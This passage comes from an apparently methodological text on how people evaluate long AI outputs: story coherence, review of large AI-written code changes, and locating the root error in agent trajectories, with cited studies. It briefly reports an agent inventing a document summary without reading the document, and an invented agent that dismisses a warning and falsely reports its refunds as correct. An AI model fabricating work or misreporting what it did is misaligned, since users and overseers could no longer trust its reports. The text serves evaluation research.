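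Raters who judged clauses still had to read the long source. In another test, Krishna and colleagues altered 50 clauses, left 50 alone, and highlighted source sentences that seemed relevant. Raters were right 93% of the time without highlights and 92% with them, even when the researchers chose the highlights by hand. Almost all the annotators questioned said they needed to read the entire source first, partly to follow the plot and work out who the pronouns referred to.

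### One contradiction among a hundred sound clauses

A rater can judge the faithfulness of a clause by comparing it with a fixed source, but coherence has no such source. Marta's drive across the bridge, for example, is wrong only because of another clause. Krishna and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not carry over to coherence.

Suppose 100 of the 101 clauses in Marta's story are sound, but in the other one she drives across the burned bridge to reach her brother in time, which ruins the ending. A second story has five clumsy connections between sentences, but its ending makes sense.

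| Story and method | Clauses marked as faulty | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Marta's story, each clause judged alone | 0 of 101 | 100% |
| Marta's story, each clause judged against what came before | 1 of 101 | 99% |
| Marta's story, both conflicting clauses marked | 2 of 101 | 98% |
| Second story, clumsy connections marked | 5 of 101 | 95% |

Marta's story comes out ahead in every case. In the first row, the rater never sees the contradiction, because each clause is fine on its own. In the next two, the rater finds it, but averaging almost hides it. This gets worse with length, since a 9,000-word story has about 1,000 clauses and marking one lowers the score by only a tenth of a percentage point.

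Judging only half the clauses makes contradictions even harder to catch. Each rater has about a 25% chance of getting both conflicting clauses. If three raters get different random halves, there is a 58% chance that at least one of them gets both, and that rater still has to notice the conflict. Krishna and colleagues warn that partial annotation may miss problems in summaries with very few errors. The summaries they studied had many errors, but good long outputs from current models may have only one or two.

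Researchers can solve part of the problem by asking raters whether each sentence fits everything before it. In *Progressive Generation of Long Text with Pretrained Language Models*, three student raters did this for generated news articles of up to 1,024 tokens, with 50 articles per system. They marked each sentence as coherent or not with the preceding context, and also gave each article a coherence score from 1 to 5.

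| System | Fluency (1 to 5) | Coherence of the passage (1 to 5) | Sentences that fit the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 4.59 | 2.95 | 70.3% |
| GPT2-Small | 4.42 | 3.41 | 74.7% |
| Summary (plans with a short summary first) | 4.39 | 3.37 | 76.2% |
| ProGen-4 (the new system) | 4.46 | 3.83 | 86.2% |

The two coherence measures mostly agree, and both rank the most fluent system last. GPT2-Small and Summary swap places, but by margins too small to mean much. These older models made so many mistakes that counting faulty sentences was informative. If a long story had only one serious fault, the sentence measure would dilute it, just as the clause average does. It also can't detect an omission, because each sentence present may still fit what came before.

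An evaluator can reduce the dilution by weighting faults by severity. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) wrote such a rule for an LLM judge of stories in *POLARIS*. Under this rule, a single severe fault can justify most or all of the penalty available for that kind of problem. They didn't test the rule with human raters, and it helps only once a rater has found the fault. A simpler safeguard is to report each output's most serious fault next to its average, so that readers don't take 99% to mean nearly perfect.

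### Units for faults of overall structure

If a fault lies in the relation between two passages, raters should judge that relation as a unit. The three units described here are proposals, so evaluators should test them on a few outputs with planted faults before relying on them.

The first unit is a link between distant passages. Someone reads the story and lists the places where a later event depends on an earlier fact, as Marta's journey depends on the state of the bridge. A rater then sees both passages, with the text between them available, and judges whether both can be true. If a story has 12 such links and one is broken, the score is 92% instead of 99%, and the evaluator can report separately whether the ending depends on the broken one. The score covers only the listed links, so the list should include links that seem sound, and a second person should list the links in some of the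 stories independently to show how many the first person missed.

Raters need a different kind of record to check whether a story follows through on what it sets up. As they read, they write down every question, plan or threat that the story seems to raise. Suppose that in chapter 2 Marta's brother gives her a sealed letter to open after his death. When he dies in chapter 9, the rater looks for the letter. At the end, raters mark each entry as resolved, left open on purpose or forgotten. They can then point to a specific entry even when the problem is something the story left out.

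Chapter summaries can bring distant facts close together. After each chapter, a rater writes about 60 words on where the characters are, what has changed and who knows what. A second person reads the summaries in order and checks any apparent contradiction against the full text. Twelve summaries total about 720 words, almost exactly the average length of the FlawedFictions stories. Students identified 64% of the faulty stories in that set, but the detection rate with summaries is likely to be lower because a summary can omit the detail that causes a contradiction.

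The summariser may also repair the story without realising it, as readers often do when they recall a scrambled or contradictory text. Giving each chapter to a different person prevents some of this. Someone who reads only chapter 9 doesn't know that the bridge burned down and will report that Marta drove across it. But they don't know which details matter either, so the form should ask for the same facts about every chapter, including the date, the place and how each character got there.

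### One output at a time or two

Evaluators also have to decide whether raters should score each output separately or choose between two. Läubli and colleagues cite earlier research by Chris Callison-Burch and others, in which raters agreed more closely when ranking translations than when scoring them from 1 to 5. A ranking doesn't show how much better the winner is, though, or whether both outputs share a serious fault.

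Rajendhran and colleagues had raters score each story separately when they compared their story-writing model with two others. They said the stories were fairly long and they expected comparing pairs to be much more mentally demanding. They didn't test this expectation, but it is reasonable. Two stories from the same prompt may have similar premises, and a rater could easily attribute a fact from one to the other and report a contradiction that isn't there.

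Two annotators with experience in copy-editing or freelance writing scored the 60 pieces after eight practice items. Their overall scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, differed by 1.13 points on average. Weighted kappa was 0.36, and the intraclass correlation for the average of the two was 0.54. By the formula used earlier for the HANNA ratings, that implies a correlation of about 0.37 for one annotator, and an evaluator would need about seven such annotators per piece to reach 0.8. These figures are for overall quality, and agreement on coherence may differ. In one published example, a wedding speech, one annotator gave coherence a 5 and the other a 1. The requested length was only 800 words, so length can't explain every disagreement.

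The researchers then used the separate scores to work out which system won on each prompt. Their model tied with the larger of its two competitors in 13 of 40 comparisons. Direct comparison might have settled some of those ties.

Separate scoring also reduces reading when there are many systems. Five systems make ten pairs, so if different people judge each pair, they read 20 stories in total for every prompt, compared with five if each story is scored once on its own. A sensible compromise for long outputs is to have raters score each one separately and list its faults as they read. If two scores are close, a rater who has read both outputs can then choose between them using the lists. Half the raters should read the two outputs in the opposite order.

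### Matching the question to the fault

Different faults call for different displays and questions. For each kind of fault, the table lists the minimum a rater needs to see and a question that makes them look for that fault.

| Kind of fault | What to show | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Awkward or ungrammatical wording | Single sentences or a short excerpt | Is this sentence natural and correct? |
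| A sentence or scene that doesn't follow from the one before | Neighbouring passages | Does the second passage follow from the first? |
| A name or term that changes | Every passage that mentions the person or thing | Do these passages clearly refer to the same one? |
| A contradiction between distant facts | Both passages, with the text between them available | Can both be true in this story? |
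| Scenes in the wrong order | The whole output, with a summary of each scene | Does any scene depend on something that hasn't happened yet? |
| A forgotten promise or question | The whole output, with the list the rater made while reading | Is each entry resolved, left open on purpose or forgotten? |
| A conclusion that doesn't fit the opening purpose | The original request, the whole output and its section summaries | Does the conclusion answer the request, and do the sections support it? |
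| Faults that matter to the reader's overall judgement | The whole output, then the faults found | What score would you give before and after seeing these faults? |

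## Judging large code changes

A program can contain faults like Marta's drive across the burned bridge, but a code reviewer usually sees less of the program than a reader sees of a story. Programmers propose a change as a pull request, which displays the lines added and removed in each file. Reviewers don't see unchanged code unless they look for it. If the reviewers are satisfied, the project's maintainers merge the change into the shared program.

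In a coherent change, the parts are consistent about the data they exchange, such as the date formats in the earlier booking program. The change also uses the program's existing mechanisms instead of duplicating them, because someone will eventually correct one copy and forget the other. Finally, the design should let programmers add a likely feature without rewriting much of the existing code.

### A change in which every file reads well

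Suppose an agent adds cancellations and a display of free seats to a booking program for Piet's ferry. The change includes these functions, each in its own file:

```python
# bookings.py
def bookings_for(sailing):
    return Booking.filter(sailing=sailing)

# cancel.py
def cancel(booking):
    booking.status = "cancelled"   # keep the record for the accounts
    booking.save()

# seats.py
def seats_left(sailing):
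    return sailing.capacity - len(bookings_for(sailing))
```

Each function is short and does what its name suggests. One test cancels a booking and checks that the record remains, with its new status. Another makes three bookings on a 40-seat sailing and checks that 37 seats are left. Both tests pass, but the code still counts cancelled bookings as taken seats, so cancellations on a sold-out sailing don't free any seats for new passengers.

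A test that fills the ferry, cancels one booking and tries to sell the seat again would catch this. But someone has to think of that combination, and an agent that overlooked it when writing the code may overlook it again when writing the tests. If `seats.py` had already existed, the pull request wouldn't display it.

Tests help less with the other structural faults. Suppose `cancel.py` also has its own routine for rounding refunds, even though the program already has one. All tests pass as long as the two routines round the same way. Or suppose six functions each contain the rule that passengers must cancel 24 hours ahead. The program works, but if Piet wants a different deadline in winter, someone has to edit all six functions.

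| Fault | When tests catch it | What the reviewer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Two parts disagree about the data | When a test runs both parts on data that exposes the conflict | Compare the code that writes the data with the code that reads it |
| A second mechanism for the same job | Rarely, while both copies behave alike | Search the rest of the program |
| A design that the next change will break | Usually not until someone makes that change | Try a likely next change |

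### How position affects what reviewers find

Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, asked 106 developers to review a code change of five Java files, each 44 to 63 lines long. They planted a bug in the first file and an unrelated one in the last, and swapped the two files for about half the participants. One bug was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, and the other was a missing `break` statement that doubled the shipping cost for British customers. They didn't mention the bugs to participants beforehand.

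| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Of the 56 participants who saw the discount bug's file first, 34 found the bug, compared with 18 of the 50 who saw it last, a 64% reduction in the odds of finding it. The difference for the missing `break` was smaller and could easily be chance. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, yet 73% said position hadn't affected whether they found the discount bug.

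Thirty of the 106 developers found neither bug, even in a change of about 250 lines. A reviewer could recognise each bug within one file, and the researchers had deliberately minimised links between distant files. The cancellation fault should be harder to find, because a reviewer has to consider two files together that each look correct.

*Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, provides some evidence for this from an experiment with 50 participants. According to Fregnan and colleagues, reviewers' working memory was associated with finding faults spread over separate pieces of code, but only weakly with finding other kinds. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* cites the same experiment as showing that reviewers do significantly better on small changes.

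An evaluator could test how the size of a change affects whether reviewers catch structural faults by planting the cancellation fault in changes of 5, 15 and 40 files. Some reviewers would get `cancel.py` and `seats.py` next to each other, and others would get them far apart. The evaluator would measure the false alarm rate with a sound version, in which `bookings_for` leaves out cancelled bookings. If reviewers catch the fault less often in larger changes even when the two files are adjacent, the distance between the files alone can't explain the misses.

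### Rules about the size of a change

Outside experiments, many reviewers also follow the displayed order. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next file in the list. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so a file's name can influence how much attention it gets.

The consequences for software quality are less clear. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 pull requests with more than one file and checked which files later appeared in a bug fix. The share that did rose from 56.7% of files listed first to 61.5% of those listed thirtieth. Such high rates suggest that the measure includes many files whose reviewed change was sound, since a programmer may edit a file while fixing a bug that came from elsewhere. The kinds of files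 also differ by position, because alphabetical order tends to put test files late.

Rahman and colleagues found that each additional file in a code change lowered the odds of a given file receiving any comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten more files would lower the odds by about 60%. But files with more comments were no less likely to appear in a later bug fix, perhaps because complicated files attract both comments and bugs.

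The rate of later bug fixes was lowest for changes of about ten files and higher for very small and very large ones. The researchers suggest that a very small change may give reviewers too little context. Another possible explanation is that very small changes are often repairs to files that already cause trouble. The pull requests averaged only 2.3 files, so the data include few very large changes.

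Companies and open-source projects often tell programmers to keep pull requests small. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) reviews research on pull request size, much of it about speed and acceptance. In one project with 1,475 pull requests, size had a significant effect on review time. A study of 97,463 pull requests from 30 projects couldn't establish that more changed lines meant a longer wait. Neither result shows how many faults reviewers miss at a given size, so neither justifies a specific line limit.

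A limit based on the number of faults found per hundred lines needs checking too. A reviewer who reports four faults in every change finds two per hundred lines in a 200-line change but only half a fault per hundred in an 800-line one. The lower rate could mean that the reviewer paid less attention to the larger change or that it had fewer faults per line to begin with. Planting a known number of faults in each change avoids this problem by showing what share of them the reviewer finds.

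Small pull requests are easier to read, and splitting a large change into them may well help reviewers find local faults. But splitting can also make structural faults harder to find. If one pull request adds cancellations and another adds the seat display, two reviewers can approve them without either seeing the conflict.

### Changes that pass tests but fail review

AI-written changes often pass a project's tests without being good enough to merge. For *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Staff reviewed 15 of the resulting changes and found that none was ready to merge, although four had passed the tests that human programmers wrote for the same tasks.

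All four passing changes included too few tests. Three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or related problems, two had other code quality problems, and one had a fault in its main functionality that the human-written tests missed. METR's staff estimated that a programmer would need an average of 26 minutes to make each one acceptable. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and four changes are too few to establish how often tests miss a serious fault.

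METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three projects to judge 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also judged 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the acceptance rates for AI changes by 0.68, so a rate of 34% counts as 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

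The 68% is also a reason to be cautious about treating a single maintainer's verdict as the right answer. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many rejections were probably over details. Standards may also have changed since the projects accepted these changes.

The maintainers' reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to solve the original problem. These categories are too broad to show how many faults were structural. The human-written changes in this benchmark averaged about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in METR's earlier study, so two distant parts of a change had little room to conflict. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and none could revise its work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would.

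Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI has warned that tests from pull requests can be too strict as benchmarks, because programmers wrote them for one particular solution. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. When it checked this assumption on 27 tasks, it found only one where the tests had wrongly failed a change.

### What flat merge and revert rates show

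Even good reviewers can't find faults in code they aren't assigned to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

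| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer's silent approvals roughly doubled while their commented reviews stayed at about three a month. This suggests that they were giving many changes less attention, although a silent approval may also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

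The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%. He and colleagues describe this as essentially flat, but the share that didn't merge rose from 9% to 15%. Even a constant merge rate would be weak evidence about quality, because the company had changed who reviewed the code and had begun to approve some of it automatically. If reviewers become less strict, the merge rate can stay the same while the code gets worse.

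Reverts, in which programmers undo a merged change, provide better evidence because they happen after the code has been used. Their share of pull requests declined slightly. The researchers estimate that, at the usage level of April 2026, AI use increased each developer's reverts by 40% and total pull requests by 80%, which would lower the share of reverts by about 22%.

Programmers usually revert a change when it soon causes visible damage and is easy to remove. The ferry's cancellation fault causes no damage until a sailing sells out, and then someone will probably correct `seats_left` in a new pull request rather than revert the original change. A duplicated rounding routine may never lead to a revert. The researchers also looked for follow-up fixes, but only those by the same author within 7 or 14 days, and they had no data on which files the fixes changed. They conclude that there was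 no sudden drop in quality but that they can't rule out some harm to quality, which seems right.

The company is only one case, and public evidence on human review is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests that showed traces of AI. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for most of it.

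### How structure decays as agents extend their own code

Code quality often decays over many changes that each look reasonable. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 36 problems divided into a total of 196 stages. In one problem, the agent first writes a search tool for Python files, then adds support for two more languages, pattern matching, automatic corrections and finally three more languages. The agent must build on its own earlier code, so language-specific shortcuts in the first stage make later stages harder.

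The researchers measured how far complexity had collected in a few functions. They used cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function and rises with each additional condition. For each function,

mass = complexity × √(lines of code),

and for the whole program,

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 12 and four 16-line functions with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 120 and each small one has a mass of 12, so erosion is 120/168, or 71%.

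Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and the share of redundant or duplicated lines rose in 75.5%. Average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. The comparison favours the projects to some extent, because people could review and reorganise their code, while the agents worked alone. Instructions to avoid redundant code improved the agents' initial code but generally didn't stop it from getting worse. The agents used models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better.

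One agent's main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. Seven command-line options each had the same pair of branches, which the agent could have replaced with one shared function. A reviewer who saw only the lines for the newest option would find them short and readable. The repetition is obvious in the complete function, so reviewers should sometimes read whole files instead of only the changed lines.

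Orlanski and colleagues used automatic measures and no human reviewers, so we don't know at which stage a person would have objected. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) offers some clues from real reviews. Farrag used a program to look for review comments that name existing code outside the change, as a reviewer would when pointing out a function to reuse. Of 92,042 comments on agent-written pull requests, 6.5% did so. The odds of a comment doing so were 35% higher for each tenfold increase in the number of code files, and the pattern was similar for human-written pull requests.

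The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references. It still isn't a detection rate, since nobody knows how many of the changes needed such a comment. Farrag also cites 2021 work by Paixao and colleagues, in which developers discussed architectural effects in only about a third of the changes that significantly altered a program's modules. He describes another project in which agents often missed chances to reuse code, yet reviewers responded to their work with more neutral or positive emotion than to human work. Reviewers notice some structural problems, but a lack of objections is weak evidence that there are none.

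### A procedure for reviewing structure

Reviewers can look for structural faults before they read each file in detail. The procedure below follows from the evidence above, but an evaluator should test it on changes with planted faults before relying on it.

Reviewers begin with the design. Before opening any files, they read the request and the description of the change, then write down what the program must guarantee once the change is made. For the ferry, one guarantee is that Piet can sell a cancelled seat again. They also search the existing program for code that already does part of the job, because the pull request won't show it. Reviewers may find the reason for a design choice in the log of the agent's work, but the code still has to meet the guarantees. If the design is wrong, they can return the change without spending hours on its details.

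The reviewer next checks the interfaces, where one part of the program passes data to another. For each new or altered piece of data, the reviewer finds every place that writes it and every place that should take it into account, including in unchanged files. In the ferry program, `cancel` writes a new status, but `seats_left` counts bookings without checking it. Comparing the two functions reveals the fault, even though each looks correct on its own.

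The reviewer then reads the files in order of dependency, starting with the definitions that other files use. If the change has several independent parts, a second reviewer should read those parts in a different order so that the same files don't come last for both. Reviewers should mark which files they have read, since a file without comments may be either sound or unread.

The last step is a trial extension, in which someone makes a likely next change on a copy of the program. The evaluator should choose the change before anyone reads the code, or the choice may favour a design they already like. For the ferry program, the change could be to let one booking cover several seats. A programmer gets a fixed time to make it, perhaps an hour, and records how many existing functions they had to alter, whether they changed the same rule in several places, and which earlier tests failed. An agent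 can do this more cheaply, but someone must read the result, because an agent can finish the task by copying more code.

To compare two agents' programs, the evaluator should try the same two or three extensions on both, since any single extension may happen to suit one of the designs. The extensions should be ones that users might really request. Asking Piet's program to handle airline bookings would penalise a simple design for lacking flexibility that a ferry doesn't need.

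## Judging agent trajectories

People read an agent's trajectory to see how it produced its work, which the finished work doesn't show. They usually want to know whether the run succeeded, where it went wrong if it didn't, and whether the agent followed its instructions throughout. Raters agree well on whether a run succeeded, but much less on where a failure began.

In this short invented run, Piet has cancelled the ferry's sailing on 3 April and wants an agent to refund the passengers.

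| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Piet asks the agent to refund everyone booked on the cancelled sailing of 3 April, and to show him the list of names first. |
| 2 | The agent searches the bookings for "03/04" and gets 12 names. The program writes the month first, so these people sailed on 4 March. |
| 3 | The agent opens the sailing's record, which has the status "completed". It assumes that nobody has updated the status yet. |
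| 4 | The agent shows Piet the 12 names, and he approves them. |
| 5 | The agent refunds the 12 people. |
| 6 | The agent reports that it has refunded everyone on the cancelled sailing. |

The run failed because the money went to the wrong passengers, although the agent followed Piet's instruction to show him the list first. Two careful raters could disagree about the root step, the step they trace the failure to. One chooses step 2, because the wrong search supplied the names for everything that followed. The other chooses step 3, where the agent saw evidence that its guess was wrong and explained it away. This rater argues that the search in step 2 was a reasonable guess, since nothing had yet revealed the date format.

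### Whether the run succeeded

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Recovery*, asked ten graduate students to judge runs in which agents used a desktop computer for tasks such as ordering goods and sending emails. Each task had a list of pass-or-fail criteria, and a run counted as complete only if it met all of them. For three of the agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the runs.

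| Agent | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Runs judged complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-32B | 89.2% | 0.77 | about 36% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 98.6% | 0.86 | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 97.7% | 0.88 | about 10% |

The last column is an estimate based on the other agreement statistics that Hu and colleagues published. Because most runs failed, the raw agreement overstates the raters' reliability, but the kappas, from 0.77 to 0.88, are also high.

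The criteria probably explain much of this agreement. The students didn't have to decide what counted as success, and they could often check a criterion against the final state of the computer. But some criteria require the full record. In one run, GPT 5.5 had to open a project document, summarise it and email the summary to a colleague for sign-off. It invented the work plan, the collaborators and the deadline without ever opening the document. Someone who read only the email would have no reason to suspect this.

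### Where the run went wrong

Errors in long runs often stay hidden for some time. Hu and colleagues' annotators also marked the root step and the first step at which the error became visible. The typical gap was 17 steps, and in 60% of the runs where the error became visible, it did so only at the final step. These delays may be longer than usual because Hu and colleagues joined shorter tasks together so that later work depended on earlier results. They published no figures for annotator agreement on the root steps.

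The most detailed figures come from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The runs come from five existing benchmarks, and a travel-planning benchmark supplied three fifths of them. *LongRCA Bench* defines the root of a failure as the earliest step that introduces a decisive error, meaning one that is relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end of the run. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction, the root is the step that gives the instruction, not the step that carries it out.

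The annotators were 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science who had practised on 100 runs. Each read the task, the full record and the outcome, with model-written summaries of the activity as a guide. They then independently named the responsible role (such as the planner or the agent in charge of accommodation), the root step and their reasons. Some runs had more than one annotator, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The table compares agreement within these pairs with the agreement expected if two people picked steps at random from a 156-step run. The numbers of pairs in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

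| Distance between the two labels | Pairs | Share | Random picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same step | 125 | 40.3% | 0.6% |
| 1 to 5 steps | 31 | 10.0% | 6% |
| 6 to 20 steps | 36 | 11.6% | 18% |
| More than 20 steps | 118 | 38.1% | 75% |

The students agreed far more often than chance would predict, but when they disagreed, they usually chose steps that were far apart. Of the 185 pairs of labels that differed, 118 were more than 20 steps apart, so those students were probably blaming different events. Counting labels within five steps of each other as agreement raises the rate only from 40.3% to 50.3%. Agreement on the responsible role was higher, at 66.1%, but there are far fewer roles than steps to choose from.

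Raters looking for the root error in a failed run have many errors to choose from. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *TRAJDEBUG*, had three computer science undergraduates mark every error in 50 failed runs averaging about 27 steps. Counting only errors that all three marked, each run had 7.6 on average. The agents later repaired 62% of the errors that weren't the root, and another 7% had no later effect. The students' agreement (kappa) was 0.54 on whether a step contained an error and 0.38 on what became of the error afterwards, and a rater has to judge both to find the root.

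One of Zhang and colleagues' examples shows how fine the distinctions can be. An agent planning a trip mistook nightly prices for two-night totals and recorded several properties this way in a single output, which covers steps 73 to 77. The annotation gives step 73 as the root because the misreading begins there. But the plan used the property from step 74, so a rater who traced the wrong total back to its source could reasonably choose that step instead. The agent later corrected a separate mistake in the food and activity budget but left the lodging total unchanged. A rater who skimmed the record could think the agent had fixed the whole budget.

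Two experts settled the students' disagreements, and the researchers dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of unresolved ambiguity, invalid labels or weak evidence. The published set therefore has a single root for every run, even where the students' answers were far apart. The best automatic method found the exact root in 24.1% of runs, a low score that looks better given that two students agreed in only 40.3% of pairs.

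Labels can still be useful for comparing methods when annotators disagree. For each run with several annotators, Zhang and colleagues picked one of the human labels at random, then ranked six methods against the resulting set of labels. They repeated this 10,000 times, and their own method came first every time. A lead that large holds up despite a lot of noise in the labels, but a difference of one or two points might not.

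### How selection raises published agreement

Qi and colleagues report much higher agreement on the root step. Their definition, from a 2025 benchmark called *Who&When*, is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Three annotators labelled each run. Fleiss' kappa was 0.91 for airline and retail customer-service runs averaging 29 steps. For coding runs averaging 120 steps it was 0.674, and pairs of annotators chose the same step 66.7% of the time. (Kappa can't exceed the raw agreement, so one of these two figures must be slightly off.)

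The coding figures leave out the runs that were hardest to judge. Qi and colleagues began with 110 runs, dropped the 24 in which no two annotators chose the same step, and calculated agreement only for the other 86. The breakdown below follows from the 66.7% figure.

| Annotators' choices | Runs | Agreeing pairs per run |
|---|---|---|
| All three chose the same step | 43 | 3 of 3 |
| Two of the three chose the same step | 43 | 1 of 3 |
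| All three chose different steps (dropped) | 24 | 0 of 3 |

Pairs of annotators agreed in 172 of 258 comparisons (66.7%) across the 86 runs that were kept. Across all 110 original runs, they agreed in 172 of 330 (52%), because no two annotators agreed on any of the 24 dropped runs. All three annotators agreed on only 39% of the original runs.

This kind of selection raises measured agreement even when raters are guessing. If three people each pick at random from ten plausible steps, any two of them agree 10% of the time. If an evaluator keeps only the runs in which at least two agreed, pairwise agreement in those runs is about 36%.

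Dropping the disputed runs is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs an accepted answer for each item, and Qi and colleagues explain in an appendix what they did. But readers could mistake the 0.674 for a measure of how well people can locate failures in long coding runs. The main text could encourage this mistake, because it states that majority voting gave usable labels for 91.9% of the coding runs. According to the appendix, that figure is for labels of the type of conflict, not the root step. For the root step, 86 of 110 runs (78%) had a majority. Anyone publishing such labels should report agreement both for all the runs and for those they kept.

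The annotators also saw details of the failing tests, along with root steps that three language models had proposed. These proposals may have raised agreement by drawing the annotators to the same steps.

### Tracing the failure backwards

Raters who read a run from the beginning have to judge each error before they know what it led to. The annotators for *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) worked backward from the end. They started with the failing test output, found the step that had produced the error, and asked which earlier decision had led to that step. They repeated the question until they reached a step with no error before it, or a cause unrelated to the agent's earlier decisions. The last faulty decision they reached was the root cause.

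In Piet's run, the chain starts with the refunds to the wrong people at step 5. Those refunds came from the list at step 4, which came from the search at step 2. Nothing before step 2 is wrong, so the chain ends there. Step 3 isn't part of the chain, because the agent would have refunded the same people even if it had never opened the sailing's record. Two raters who follow this method will probably both choose step 2.

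They would agree partly because the method ignores missed chances to correct a mistake. This suits a programmer who wants to fix the date search, but someone who wants to know why the agent dismissed a clear warning would learn more from step 3.

Two people independently annotated a random 15% of the runs, and Cohen's kappa for the root step was 0.73. The annotators were the researchers themselves. They had a reference solution, could rerun commands to check doubtful cases, and saw how many different agents had attempted the same task. Any of these factors, or the length of the runs, could have raised agreement.

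| Study | Average steps per run | Annotators | Agreement on the root step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 156 | Computer science students | 40.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 120 | Trained annotators with AI proposals | 66.7% after selection, 52% before |
| Li and colleagues (CodeTracer) | about 20 to 44, depending on the agent software | The researchers | Kappa 0.73 |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 29 | Trained annotators with AI proposals | 91.2% (kappa 0.91) |

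Percent agreement and kappa are roughly comparable here, because two people choosing among dozens of steps seldom agree by chance. Agreement is lower in the sets with longer runs, but the sets also differ in their tasks, definitions, annotators and step-counting methods. To measure how much backward tracing contributes, an evaluator would have to give the same runs to two groups of similar raters and ask only one group to work backward from the end.

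### Testing labels by rerunning the agent

All of these figures measure agreement, and two raters can agree on the wrong step. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested labels against something other than another opinion. They restarted an agent from successive points in its own failed run and measured how often it went on to succeed. If h_t is the record of the first t steps, its value is

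V(h_t) = probability that the same agent succeeds if it continues from h_t with its remaining steps,

and the loss at step t is

Δ_t = V(h_{t−1}) − V(h_t).

In a failed run, the losses add up to the agent's chance of success at the start. Piet's run might look like this, with invented values:

| After step | Chance of success | Loss at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the request) | 80% | |
| 2 (the wrong search) | 50% | 30 points |
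| 3 (the dismissed warning) | 15% | 35 points |
| 4 (Piet's approval) | 10% | 5 points |
| 5 (the refunds) | 0% | 10 points |

After the wrong search, the agent still succeeds in half of the reruns, often because it reacts to the word "completed" and checks the date. Both raters chose a step at which the agent's chance of success fell sharply.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to coding tasks. To restart from a step, a program repeats the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the environment and checks that it gets the same results. The agent then receives the record up to that step and continues, and the task's own tests determine whether it succeeds. The researchers ran eight continuations from every fifth step (every tenth after step 50), then narrowed down where the success rate fell most and ran more continuations there. They also looked for the point of no return, the earliest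 step from which they could be confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

This took an average of 331 continuations for each of 47 failed runs. About a quarter of the runs the researchers tried to replay gave different results the second time, so they couldn't use them. The failed runs came from only 21 of 150 tasks, because the method can measure a drop in the agent's chance of success only on tasks where the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

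A rater with a software engineering background labelled 30 of the failed runs, mixed with 10 successful ones, without knowing which were which. The rater was asked to find the earliest thought or action that was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time. The rater reported a mistake in only one of the successful runs, but found none in seven of the failed ones. The labels for the other 23 failed runs were as follows.

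| Position of the label | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the largest loss | 3 |
| At the largest loss | 2 |
| After the largest loss, up to the point of no return | 8 |
| After the point of no return | 10 |

In one run, the agent's success rate fell from 9 in 32 after step 5 to 0 in 32 after step 6. At step 6 the agent only searched for a file, but it had just decided that the bug was in a different part of the program. The annotator marked step 20. Of the 18 labels that came after the largest loss, half were within eight steps of it, so a programmer using such labels should look at the steps before the marked one. In two runs, however, the distance was 94 steps.

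Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, independently labelled the same runs from the same pages and chose the same step as the human reader in nine of the failed runs. According to the published tables, one of those steps was at the largest loss, one came before it and seven came after it. Nine is a small number, and one of the readers was a model, but their agreement clearly did not guarantee that the agent had lost its chances at that step.

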